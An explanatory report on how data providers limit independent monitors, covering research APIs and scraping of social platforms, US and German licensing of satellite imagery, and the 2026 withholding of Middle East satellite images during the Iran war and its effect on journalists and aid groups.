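# How data providers cut off independent monitors: satellite imagery, platform data and access to AI models

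## What independent monitors do and how a data provider can cut them off

An independent monitor is a person or group that collects and publishes evidence about an organisation but is not part of that organisation or the government. Examples include journalists who check a ministry's account of an air strike, academics who study what a social network recommends to teenagers, watchdog groups that count civilian deaths, and outside evaluators who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities. Police forces and intelligence agencies gather similar evidence, but they work for a government and publish little of it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025), an expert report on social media data, leaves them out of its definition of a researcher, which includes journalists, civil society groups, academics and ordinary platform users.

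Most monitors depend on data that someone else holds, such as a satellite company, a social media platform, an AI developer or a public body that keeps a register. This data provider sets the terms of access and can change them. An access restriction is any step a provider takes to narrow access. Since 2023, X (formerly Twitter) has put a steep price on data that researchers used to get free, Meta has closed CrowdTangle, the tool with which journalists followed public posts on Facebook, and the satellite company Planet Labs has withheld its images of the 2026 war in the Middle East.

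### What monitors add, and where their data comes from

Official accounts need independent checking because they are often late or incomplete, and some are wrong. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes how Airwars, a London watchdog group, used satellite images to identify the Israeli military vehicles likely responsible for a 2023 attack that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah in southern Lebanon. Company statements need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements about two large data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, with satellite images of the sites, and found inconsistencies.

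Few monitors could take such pictures themselves. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American non-profit, launched its own satellite, MethaneSAT, in March 2024 to measure methane leaks from oil and gas sites. It cost $88 million, and ground crews lost contact with it on 20 June 2025, as Webb (2025) reported in *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark*. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a commercial image costs between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Buying images is the sensible choice for almost all monitors, but it leaves them exposed to the seller's decisions.

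Money is not the only obstacle, because a determined outsider can gather some data, but other data exists only inside the provider. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group tracks AI data centres with images bought from vendors such as Vantor and Airbus, free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, building and air-quality permits, and occasionally drone footage. It counts the cooling units outside a building to estimate how much power the computers inside draw. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But this method can't show which company is using the computers, because AI firms rent capacity from one another under contracts that are often secret.

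Some monitoring of AI models also needs only public access. Anyone can question a public chatbot and record the answers, and NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a chapter of a US government report, notes that a test for unlawful discrimination may need only inputs and outputs. Harder questions require material that only the developer has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training data, source code, logs, and "helpful-only" models, which are versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

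When only the provider holds the data, a monitor who gets access still cannot check it. Academics waited almost two years for Facebook data through a programme called Social Science One. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, see no sign that Facebook did this on purpose, but they point out that outsiders had no second source to check the data against. Access also affects what gets studied. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites a review of ten leading journals in which nearly half of the platform studies from 2017 to 2021 relied on Twitter alone, which was smaller than its main rivals but for years shared data most freely.

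### APIs, rate limits and scraping

A program requests data from a provider's servers through an application programming interface (API). A researcher registers and receives a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. The program sends the key with each request, say for every public post that names a certain candidate on a certain day, and the server returns the matching posts. AI developers sell access to their models in the same way. The program sends a question and the server returns the model's answer, while the model stays on the developer's machines. Since every request carries a key, the provider can see who is asking and can cut off one user without affecting the others.

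A rate limit caps the number of requests a user may make in a given time. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found limits as low as about 1,000 requests a week in the research APIs of Meta and TikTok. If each request returned 100 posts, a monitor under that limit would need ten weeks to collect a million posts.

Scraping means collecting data automatically from public web pages instead of through an API. It needs no API key and lets a monitor check the data the provider supplies. Bekavac and Mayer ran accounts for invented people and recorded everything that Instagram, which Meta owns, sent to the browser. For a single post they counted 236 data fields, of which Meta's research API offered 100. Platforms block scraping technically, forbid it in their terms of service and sometimes sue. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, lawsuits against non-profit researchers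 had failed on the merits as of 2025, though the threat of a suit can be enough to scare off researchers and their funders. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that researchers who use both scraping and an API may hold back findings from scraped data for fear of losing their API access.

### The forms of access restriction

A provider seldom has to say a flat no. The table sets out eight forms, each with an invented example.

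| Form | What the provider does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Turns down a request or withdraws access it had granted | A platform rejects a university's application without comment. |
| Delay | Releases the data late | A satellite company holds images of a port for thirty days, and the ship a reporter was following has sailed. |
| Price | Sets a fee that monitors cannot pay | A free service starts to charge $3,000 a month. Banks pay and charities leave. |
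| Eligibility rules | Admits only certain kinds of user | A research tool accepts university staff and turns away freelance journalists. |
| Conditions on use or publication | Attaches duties to the data | An AI developer lets an evaluator test a model if it may approve the report first. |
| Reduced detail | Supplies a coarser or thinner version | A company register keeps the names of firms and drops those of their shareholders. |
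| Removal of archives | Takes past records away | A ministry deletes ten years of tender notices from its website. |
| Redaction | Removes passages from a document before publishing it | A developer blacks out the results of one safety test. |

Refusal is obvious, but a provider can also distort a study without stopping it, by attaching conditions to the data or supplying less of it. Many platforms, for example, require researchers to delete their copies of any post that the platform later removes, citing users' privacy. But the removed posts include those that broke the platform's rules, so a study of hate speech that complies will undercount it, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out.

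### Whom the data is about

A provider's motive to restrict access depends on its relationship to what monitors want to see. A platform or an AI developer supplies data about itself. If outsiders find harm, the company may face new rules, lawsuits or lost customers. A company that gives less access may therefore face less scrutiny, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls a "perverse incentive". *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) borrows the phrase "independence by permission" to describe researchers who take no money from a platform but cannot work without its consent. Public bodies have the same conflict of interest when they control records of their own conduct.

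Platforms also restrict access to their data for reasons other than self-protection. Posts and comments are valuable text for training AI models, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) attributes part of the recent tightening to platforms' wish to keep rival AI companies from taking that text without permission. A ban aimed at those companies can also shut out academics.

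A satellite operator has nothing of its own to hide in a photograph of a foreign air base, and in ordinary times it gains from every sale. But it has reason to withhold an image when somebody might use it to aim a weapon, or when the sale would annoy a much larger customer. The second reason matters because a newspaper's subscription is small compared with a defence ministry's. Planet Labs told CJR that defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of its business and had expanded by more than 50 per cent in a year.

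Sometimes a provider cuts off access because a government has asked it to, and the company's own interest is in keeping its licence and contracts. If the images show that government's own bombing, the government has in effect gained control of the evidence against it, through a company with no stake in what the images show. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company acted on a government's request or decided freely. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, observes that an imagery provider can be privately owned, state-licensed and government-contracted all at once, so outsiders can't tell who made the decision just from knowing who owns the company.

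### Sincere reasons and pretexts

Providers usually cite security, privacy, cost, the commercial value of the data or legal risk as their reason for cutting off access. A sixth reason, which no provider announces, is embarrassment. Each of the five stated reasons can be true and can be tested against evidence.

The most developed tests for restrictions on security grounds are in the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), or Tshwane Principles, which 22 organisations and academic centres drafted. The Principles are addressed mainly to states and don't bind satellite companies, but their tests suit such companies well. Information may be withheld only if disclosing it carries a real and identifiable risk of significant harm. The authority must give specific reasons, choose the least restrictive means and submit to independent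 review, and it may keep military plans and operations secret only while the information is of operational use. Saving officials from embarrassment does not count as a security interest. A company that cites national security needs confirmation from a public authority responsible for national security. A delay of a few days over one battlefield fits these tests much better than an open-ended hold over a whole region, and Planet Labs moved from the first towards the second in 2026. It also matters whether the adversary can get the same picture elsewhere.

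Privacy worries have a solid basis. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cites a 2010 study which showed that outsiders could re-identify people in a supposedly anonymous set of Facebook profiles. But a privacy justification is weaker when the provider shares the data with others. Facebook cited privacy when it limited what Social Science One's academics could see, yet according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, it gave private companies less restricted data for free. If the worry is cost, one would expect the provider to charge a fee close to the cost of running the service. If the worry is AI training, a licence that forbids training should address it, and a provider that still refuses a researcher willing to sign one needs another reason.

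Legal risk is the easiest of the five to check, since the provider can name the law. In August 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory, whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook also closed the team's access to its archive of political advertisements, and said that it had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order" (Fortune, 2021). The order was a settlement that required the company to protect users' data, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Within days, the agency's acting head of consumer protection wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research, and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged its claim was inaccurate (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC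 Consent Decree*). Outside researchers had also examined the extension and confirmed that it collected nothing beyond the frame of the advertisement, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2021).

Facebook's legal reason was therefore false, and its privacy reason was weak. It is harder to establish whether the company was hiding its advertising business. Facebook was still under a privacy order, so it had grounds to be nervous about any tool that copied its pages, and Levine went no further than hoping that privacy was not "a pretext to advance other aims".

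Evidence that embarrassment motivated a restriction is nearly always circumstantial. The restriction may follow a damaging story, or it may apply to critics but not to friendly users. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a war can produce both embarrassing pictures and real dangers in the same week.

### Questions to put to each case

Cases as different as a satellite blackout and a closed AI test become comparable once they answer the same questions.

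1. Who decided? The answer may be a company, a regulator, or an official who made an informal request. It determines which rules apply and whom a monitor can hold responsible.
2. What reason did the decision-maker state, and how specific was it?
3. How much notice did users get? The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants changes to research tools to come with enough warning for users to adapt, since a sudden change can wreck a study midway.
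4. What did the restriction cover, and for how long? A restriction with an end date is easier to justify and easier to test.
5. Who kept access? If advertisers, investors or government agencies still receive what monitors have lost, the pattern says a good deal about the motive.
6. What substitutes existed, at what price and quality? Some researchers build their own: Tech Policy Press' *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* describes Junkipedia, a shared repository for tracking posts across platforms, and the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University. Others give up. In a 2024 survey of more than 100 researchers, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute cites, over half had abandoned projects because they could not get data.
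7. Could anyone appeal? The Tshwane Principles call for a fair chance to challenge a refusal before both an administrative authority and a court. Private providers rarely offer anything like it. Many of the 19 researchers whom Mimizuka and colleagues interviewed about platform data had met refusals without a sufficient reason, which left them nothing definite to contest.

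## How governments control commercial satellite imagery: licences, purchases and requests

US law lets the government order satellite companies to stop taking or selling pictures of a place, a power known as shutter control. According to CJR, the government has never formally used it. Images have still disappeared from the market during several wars. In one war the Pentagon bought them, and in others companies withheld them, either on their own initiative or by agreement with a government. The method matters to monitors because it determines who is responsible and whether anyone can object.

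### What satellite companies sell

The sharpness of a satellite image depends on its spatial resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites. Its small Dove satellites photograph the world's land every day at 3 to 5 metres, according to *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026), an article by a former US Air Force officer. At 4 metres, a car is about one pixel. Planet's SkySat satellites resolve details of less than a metre, and Vantor, formerly Maxar, sells images at about 30 centimetres, at which the same car fills about 90 pixels.

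A satellite camera that picks out fine detail usually sees only a narrow strip of ground. An operator like Vantor therefore photographs mainly what customers ask for, a practice the industry calls tasking. The revisit rate is how often a satellite or fleet returns to the same spot. Operators archive past images, which customers can also search and buy.

Most evidence of damage comes from comparing pictures taken before and after an event. Because Planet's coverage is daily, its archive probably holds a picture of a bombed building from the day before the strike, even if nobody had a reason to watch the building then. With a tasked satellite, which takes pictures to order, the earlier picture exists only if someone happened to request it.

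### The American licence

The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise what private companies do in space. The United States does this for imaging satellites through the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992. Any American who operates such a satellite, and any foreigner who operates one from American soil, needs a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues the licences.

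The older rules, as they stood in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), allowed the US government to restrict some images to itself and recipients it approved, so it could in principle have denied them to the press while still using them. NOAA replaced these rules in 2020, mainly because of foreign competition. No private imaging satellites existed in 1992. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and since 2006 more than 250 foreign systems had started work or reached the planning stage. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), NOAA's notice explaining the change, gives radar satellites as an example. American licences limited radar images to 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies were selling them at 0.24 metres. American firms lost business because of the limit, and an enemy could buy the sharper images anyway.

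NOAA therefore now sorts satellites by whether anyone else already supplies equivalent data, instead of by how dangerous their images might be. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets up three tiers.

| Tier | Who else supplies equivalent data | Can the government order a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source the US does not license, such as a foreign company | No |
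| 2 | Only other US-licensed operators | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes, and it can also attach temporary conditions, normally for three years at most |

Data is "equivalent" if it is a market substitute, and NOAA compares resolution, frequency of coverage and several other technical features. Free public data, such as that from Europe's Sentinel satellites, counts. When a foreign rival begins offering equivalent data, a licence can move down to Tier 1, which frees the company from shutter control. The licence stays in Tier 1 even if the rival later goes bankrupt.

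The government therefore keeps its power only over companies that are ahead of foreign competitors. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024) lists a high number of Tier 2 licences among the informal measures of success from 2020. Tier 2 licences indicate that American companies have such a lead, and the government can still give orders to the companies that hold them.

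Tier 1 licences no longer include shutter control, but it remains fully in force for Tiers 2 and 3. CJR's statements that shutter control is part of American licences and that the 2020 rules in effect made restrictions moot are therefore each true of only some licences. Planet is difficult to classify. Foreign companies sell images as sharp as most of Planet's, but the test for assigning tiers also considers frequency, and CJR calls Planet's daily coverage unparalleled among commercial operators. If NOAA decided that a foreign company offered a good enough substitute, the government could ask or pay Planet to withhold images but could not order it to.

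### How an order would work

The regulation's term for a shutter-control order is "limited-operations directive". The procedure comes from a 2017 memorandum between government departments, which NOAA attached to the rules.

1. The Secretary of Defense decides that national security requires a limit, or the Secretary of State decides that foreign policy or an international obligation does. Neither may hand the decision to a subordinate.
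2. Officials from the departments consult one another beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent.
3. The deciding secretary sends Commerce a determination that describes the interest at risk.
4. Commerce notifies the companies immediately. A Commerce Secretary who disagrees must impose the limit anyway and object at the same time to the White House, where officials try to settle the matter within seven working days.
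5. While the order lasts, Commerce may inspect any part of a company's system at once, instead of giving the usual 48 hours' notice.

Under the memorandum, limits should apply "for the smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". Officials are also to consider milder measures, such as delaying the images, lowering their quality or narrowing the field of view. This is close to the Tshwane Principles' demand for the least restrictive means. The passage is weaker than CJR's description of it as an assurance that restrictions must be narrow, because it uses "should" and a closing clause rules out any legal rights under the memorandum. A company that thought a blackout covered too many countries could quote the sentence to officials but could not enforce it in court.

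### Why an order is hard to challenge

Under the rules, a company has 21 days to appeal decisions such as the refusal of a licence, its tier or a condition in it, on the ground that the decision was arbitrary, unlawful or clearly mistaken about the facts. The rules do not list limited-operations directives among the decisions that can be appealed. Even if a company could argue that a directive counts as a licence condition, the rules bar any appeal on the conduct of military or foreign affairs. In NOAA's example, a company appealing temporary conditions on a Tier 3 satellite may argue that officials skipped a step, but may not dispute the military reason for the conditions.

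A newspaper is in an even weaker position, because the listed decisions all concern applicants and licence holders. Its natural argument would be the First Amendment, since American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, meaning an order that forbids publication in advance. But CJR explains that shutter control is largely protected from that argument because it binds the satellite company rather than the publisher. The newspaper can still print every image it already has, but it can't buy new ones. The satellite company accepted shutter control as a condition of its licence.

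One can reply that readers end up equally ignorant either way, and that the government should not be able to do through a licence what it could not do to a newspaper directly. No court has had to rule on that argument, because there has been no formal order. The law of war does little to settle the question because, as Villanueva (2026) points out in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, it governs when an army may attack a satellite, while limits on who may see the pictures fall mainly under domestic licensing law.

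### The limit on images of Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the 1997 defence authorisation act, forbids American companies to release images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign commercial sources. It applies to all three tiers, even when there is no emergency. Kruczek calls it the only restriction in US law that singles out a country. NOAA surveys the market and publishes the permitted resolution, which for about two decades was 2 metres. At that resolution a viewer can make out buildings but can't tell a tank from a truck.

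The limit had to loosen as foreign cameras improved, but it did so late. By 2012, Kruczek writes, Europe's Airbus and the South Korean KOMPSAT satellites were already supplying sharper pictures of Israel to anyone who asked. NOAA nevertheless reaffirmed the 2-metre limit in October 2018. In 2020 it acknowledged that twelve companies in eight countries offered sharper images, and lowered the limit to 0.4 metres, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area. Until then, researchers who relied on American suppliers got blurrier images of Israel than of its neighbours.

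Unlike a shutter-control order, this limit depends on what foreign companies sell, which anyone can check in their catalogues, rather than on a military judgement. NOAA invited the public to send it such evidence, but the eight-year lag suggests that evidence alone did not make the agency act quickly.

### Buying the pictures: Afghanistan, 2001

On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began, the Pentagon's mapping agency signed a contract with Space Imaging for exclusive rights to images of the country from the company's Ikonos satellite. Ikonos was then the only commercial satellite that could take pictures at one-metre resolution. The contract cost more than $1.9 million at the outset. Space Imaging's head of government affairs called it "a wonderful business transaction", while Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group, called it "disguised censorship".

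The company had sold its images to a willing customer, so it had no injury to claim, and a news organisation would have had little basis to sue over another customer's earlier purchase. But the deal left journalists and aid groups without an independent source of sharp images during the opening phase of the war. Kruczek argues that by the time it expired, the period when they most needed the images had passed.

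The purchase worked because, in effect, only one satellite's images were for sale. During the Gaza war in 2023, the defence analyst Todd Harrison said the number of companies had made it "complicated and logistically difficult to just buy up everything on the market". A government would now have to pay dozens of sellers, some of them abroad and under no obligation to sell exclusively, and the plan would fail if any one of them refused.

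### Delays over Gaza and agreements over Ukraine

After the war in Gaza started in October 2023, Planet and Maxar began limiting or delaying their images of the area, apparently under their own policies. Kruczek cites a Defense One report from the time that the US government would not tell imagery companies to stop showing Gaza. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR in 2026 that such limits were "business as usual" and that "the only difference now" was public awareness of them. He may have meant that officials had made quiet requests before, or only that earlier delays drew little attention. Customers could not tell whether officials had made requests, and those with complaints had only their contracts to rely on.

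Someone counting destroyed buildings over a year can wait two weeks for a satellite image. A reporter checking an army's account of last night's strike can't, because news coverage may have turned to other events by the time the image arrives.

In May 2024 Ukraine announced that it had signed a memorandum with satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because Russia could exploit them. It needed the companies' consent because it has no licensing power over the large foreign operators. The government itself gave a specific and plausible reason, which is more than customers got in 2023. But the companies were not named, so a monitor who fails to get an image of a Ukrainian town cannot know whether the memorandum is the cause.

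In March 2025, after President Trump paused American intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the US government temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to the unclassified commercial images that the US buys and shares with allies. The government didn't need a shutter-control order, because it was only withholding images it had paid for. The same could happen to any monitor who gets images through a government's subscription. CJR reports that governments around the world then showed more interest in having their own satellites, which few watchdog groups can afford.

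### Germany's permanent filter

German law regulates individual orders rather than whole regions. The Satellite Data Security Act, in force since December 2007, covers high-grade imaging satellites that German companies operate or that anyone controls from German soil. The seller must check each request against criteria in a government ordinance, including the image's level of detail, the area it covers, who is asking, and how soon after capture the customer would receive it. If the request counts as sensitive, the seller needs a permit from the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, which can refuse it to protect national security or foreign relations.

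Under an American licence, the government leaves sales alone until an emergency, when it can stop them for everybody. The German filter applies every day and can block one customer's order while allowing another's. A reporter who wants a month-old picture of a damaged hospital has a better chance under the German filter, where the decision depends partly on the image's age, than under a blanket ban. But the decision also depends on who the customer is, and much of the checking happens inside the company, where a customer who is refused is unlikely to see it.

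### Why governments ask

It is much easier for a government to ask a company to restrict imagery than to order it to. A shutter-control order requires a cabinet secretary's personal decision, a determination that describes the interest at risk, and copies to the White House. Congress or the press may later obtain these documents. A government can make a request by phone. An order also applies only to Tier 2 and Tier 3 licences, while a government can ask anyone, including companies it doesn't regulate. When a company agrees to a request, the restriction becomes its own policy, so there is no government order to contest.

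Formal orders would also damage an industry that the US government wants to keep. NOAA wrote in 2020 that it wanted the United States to be the "flag of choice" for satellite operators, and that strict rules had arguably driven some of them overseas. SatNews (2026), a trade publication, similarly says that if a government stops its own companies from selling sharp images, customers buy from foreign ones. One order might do little harm by itself, but investors would take it into account in later decisions.

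Companies have their own reasons to agree to government requests. Planet, Maxar and BlackSky all hold contracts awarded in 2022 by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs America's spy satellites. The contracts were its largest purchase of commercial imagery up to then. A company with a customer of that size has reason to comply even without a threat. It may also fear that its pictures will get soldiers killed.

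In *From Imagery to Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), the defence researcher Raoul Cardellini Leipertz argues that states should stop leaving such decisions to companies' improvised judgement, and should use licence conditions or formal directions where they can. This would help monitors in some ways, because an order states who issued it and why, and the smallest-area test would at least give critics a standard to cite. But companies must obey orders, whereas they can refuse requests or lift restrictions early, and the appeal rules would not allow anyone to challenge the military reasons for an order. In April 2026, while American forces were at war with Iran, the US government again requested restrictions rather than ordering them.

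## The blackout of Middle East satellite imagery in 2026

The American request of April 2026 covered the Middle East and, according to Planet Labs, went to every provider of satellite imagery. Planet had already delayed its images of the region twice in March, saying it did so on its own initiative. After the request, it stopped the regular release of new images. CJR calls the scope and duration of the restrictions unprecedented. By early December, monitors had recovered only part of what they had lost.

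### What the images showed in the first week

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran had already shut out most Western media and cut most communications after an uprising that began in December, and internet connectivity there fell to 1 per cent of normal, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*. Gulf governments detained dozens of people to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks. Reporters depended heavily on satellites to find out what strikes had hit.

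On 2 March CNN published an image of a still-smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given the full death toll. A day later the New York Times published a first survey of damage to US military sites around the Gulf.

Images mattered even more at Minab, a city in southern Iran where a missile struck a girls' elementary school on the first day of the war. Iran says that 175 people died. President Trump denied American involvement. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) describes before-and-after pictures from Planet that showed destroyed buildings inside a neighbouring Iranian military compound and a hole in the roof of another building. Investigators used such images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as a Tomahawk,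 an American cruise missile. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), by early April numerous news organisations were reporting that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth nevertheless told Congress that the matter was still under investigation. He had earlier dismissed the outside work, saying, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen."

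### From a four-day hold to an indefinite one

Planet normally makes an image available a few hours after a satellite takes it (Arana, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). On 6 March it began to hold new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones for 96 hours. On 9 March it lengthened the hold to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CBS News and Breaking Defense (*Nowhere to hide*, 2026) both obtained the notice to customers and date it to 9 March. Some accounts date this second step to 10 or 11 March, when the press reported it.

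Planet said it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target "allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians". It had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson said that no government had directed or required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged firms to limit public access. Both accounts can be true, since officials can urge a company to restrict access without requiring it to.

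On 4 April Planet changed its explanation, telling customers by email that the US government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold" over a designated area. The company expected the policy to last until the conflict ended, according to the Reuters report *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). A shaky ceasefire began four days later, but the restriction stayed in place.

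The new policy also applied retroactively to images taken since 9 March (CJR gives 8 March, local time). Under the 14-day hold, customers should already have had access to images taken up to about 21 March, so the policy withdrew about twelve days of images. Researchers already studying that period had no chance to prepare.

Planet replaced the open archive with managed distribution, releasing selected images case by case for "urgent, mission-critical requirements or in the public interest". Planet decided which requests qualified. It also declined to tell BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, how large the closed area was. Murphy's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* reports that the team used its own account on Planet's portal to work out that the area covered most of the Middle East, including Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

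Managed distribution can help a reporter who already knows that a certain building was bombed on a certain day, but it is of little use to one who doesn't yet know where to look. Logan Williams of Bellingcat, the open-source investigation group, told CJR that the coverage and frequency of Planet's images had helped his team find new stories and follow ships that smuggled stolen grain and often faked their positions on tracking systems. Others described dropping stories about armaments and about damage to American assets that nobody had fully reported.

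Planet had written that the government's request went to all providers, but Vantor, the other large American supplier, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. Perhaps officials saw no need to ask because Vantor already withheld the images they cared about. It has long kept images of US and allied bases from news outlets. In wartime it may also limit who can order new images, or buy old ones, of areas where American or allied forces are operating or where adversaries are attacking. The company says that it makes these decisions independently and that its policies have been consistent for years.

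In March Vantor said that it would not delay the images it gives journalists through its free News Bureau, but in April it told Breaking Defense that it was "slowing distribution of News Bureau imagery in the Persian Gulf". Among smaller American operators, BlackSky declined to comment to CJR, and Capella Space, Iceye and Satellogic did not reply.

### What is open and what is closed now

On 5 July SatNews reported that Planet had quietly lifted its restrictions on the Middle East archive. The article quoted nobody from the company, and later accounts contradict its description of the reopening as complete. In late August Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still described journalists as cut off from images of Iran and Gaza. *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, a 6 October notice from the imagery reseller Apollo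 Mapping, says that "no-go security zones" had blocked orders for about six months and had since "shrunk significantly". The company asked customers to send in the area they wanted so it could check whether delivery was possible.

The fullest recent account is *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), an opinion video by the researcher Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs, published in the New York Times on 11 November. In it, Ballinger describes a blackout "for much of this year". By the time the video appeared, Planet had partly restored access, according to *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (Militarnyi, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the video. The summary adds that the restrictions had reached Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as American bases. On 2 December, *Коммерческие спутниковые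 компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026), from a Russian-language Israeli news site, again reported that companies were restricting access. The late November and December reports repeat the New York Times piece, so they are not fresh evidence of what a customer can buy this week.

Planet's partial reopening is visible in the press. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) includes a Planet picture of a Saudi airport from 18 September, supplied through Reuters. But one published picture could come from managed distribution just as easily as from an open archive.

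In July the European Union, at American request, also began to hold back free satellite data over part of the Gulf of Oman until 24 hours after capture, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026). The delay applied to the Sentinel-1 satellites, which use radar, and the Sentinel-2 satellites, which take optical images. Both belong to Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme.

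The position at the start of December, as far as outsiders can establish it, is this:

| Source | What a monitor can get |
|---|---|
| Planet | Some Middle East images again, with no public list of what remains closed. Reports name parts of the Gulf, Gaza and southern Lebanon. |
| Vantor | Images at the company's discretion in conflict areas. None of US or allied bases for news outlets, as before the war. |
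| Airbus (Europe) | Images for sale, on terms the company won't discuss. |
| Copernicus | Free images worldwide, with the 24-hour delay reported for part of the Gulf of Oman. |
| Chinese companies | Images for sale and on social media, chosen by the companies. |

No official map of the restricted area has been published, so customers find out whether a location is restricted by placing an order. The Pentagon and the National Reconnaissance Office have declined to answer questions about the requests.

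### How long a reporter would wait

Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checking matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when accounts of what happened are still in dispute.

Suppose a missile hits a building at noon on day 0. A Planet satellite photographs the site under a clear sky at ten the next morning, 22 hours after the strike. Planet normally takes, say, four hours to make the picture available.

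| Regime | Hours after the strike | When the reporter sees the image |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 22 + 4 = 26 | Day 1, mid-afternoon |
| 96-hour hold (from 6 March) | 22 + 96 = 118 | Day 5 |
| 14-day hold (from 9 March) | 22 + 336 = 358 | Day 15 |
| Indefinite withholding (from 4 April) | No fixed release | About three months later for a strike in early April, if Planet reopened that part of the archive in July |
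| Managed distribution | Depends on Planet | Whenever Planet approves the request, if it does |

Even the shortest hold missed the window by almost two days. In this example, a 48-hour hold would deliver the picture at hour 70, just in time, but any hold longer than 50 hours would miss the window. Planet's earlier practice was harsher in one respect, because it held images of Gaza for 30 days during the war there, according to Arana. But Planet kept up extensive coverage of the territory, and customers knew when each picture would arrive.

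Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told GIJN that delay mainly affects how certain his team can be early on. They can still publish, but with more qualifications until a picture confirms the finding. A 14-day hold from the outset would have delayed satellite evidence of the Minab school strike until mid-March, when the White House was denying responsibility. Strick worries that a strike whose evidence is delayed "risks becoming a contested claim rather than a documented event".

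Aid agencies need satellite images quickly. Oxfam's humanitarian lead, Magnus Corfixen, told BBC Verify that his staff could not reach water systems in Gaza and used satellite images to judge whether they still worked before deciding which equipment to send. Images that arrive months later may help historians, but they come too late for these decisions.

### What monitors used instead

In early May the Washington Post published the best-known work from the blackout, a count of damage to American bases. The count relied on pictures that Iran had released to advertise its own strikes. The reporters confirmed in several steps that the pictures were genuine, according to CJR and Kelevitch's *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026).

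1. They collected satellite images from Iranian state-affiliated media and worked out where 128 of them had been taken.
2. They laid the images over the last sharp Planet pictures still available, to see whether the buildings matched and what had changed.
3. They compared 109 of the images with pictures from Sentinel-2, which are blurrier but come from a source with no stake in Iran's claims.
4. They searched the older Planet archive separately and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that did not appear in Iran's pictures.

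The count came to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The damage included radar systems that help warn of incoming attacks.

The method was sound for proving damage, but Iran published the strikes it was proud of, so its pictures would not show how many missiles missed. The ten extra structures prove that the collection also missed some hits, so the total is a minimum. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that recent Planet images would have made the analysis more precise and removed any doubt about authenticity. Iranian propaganda pictures also could not show what American bombs had done inside Iran if Iran chose not to publish it.

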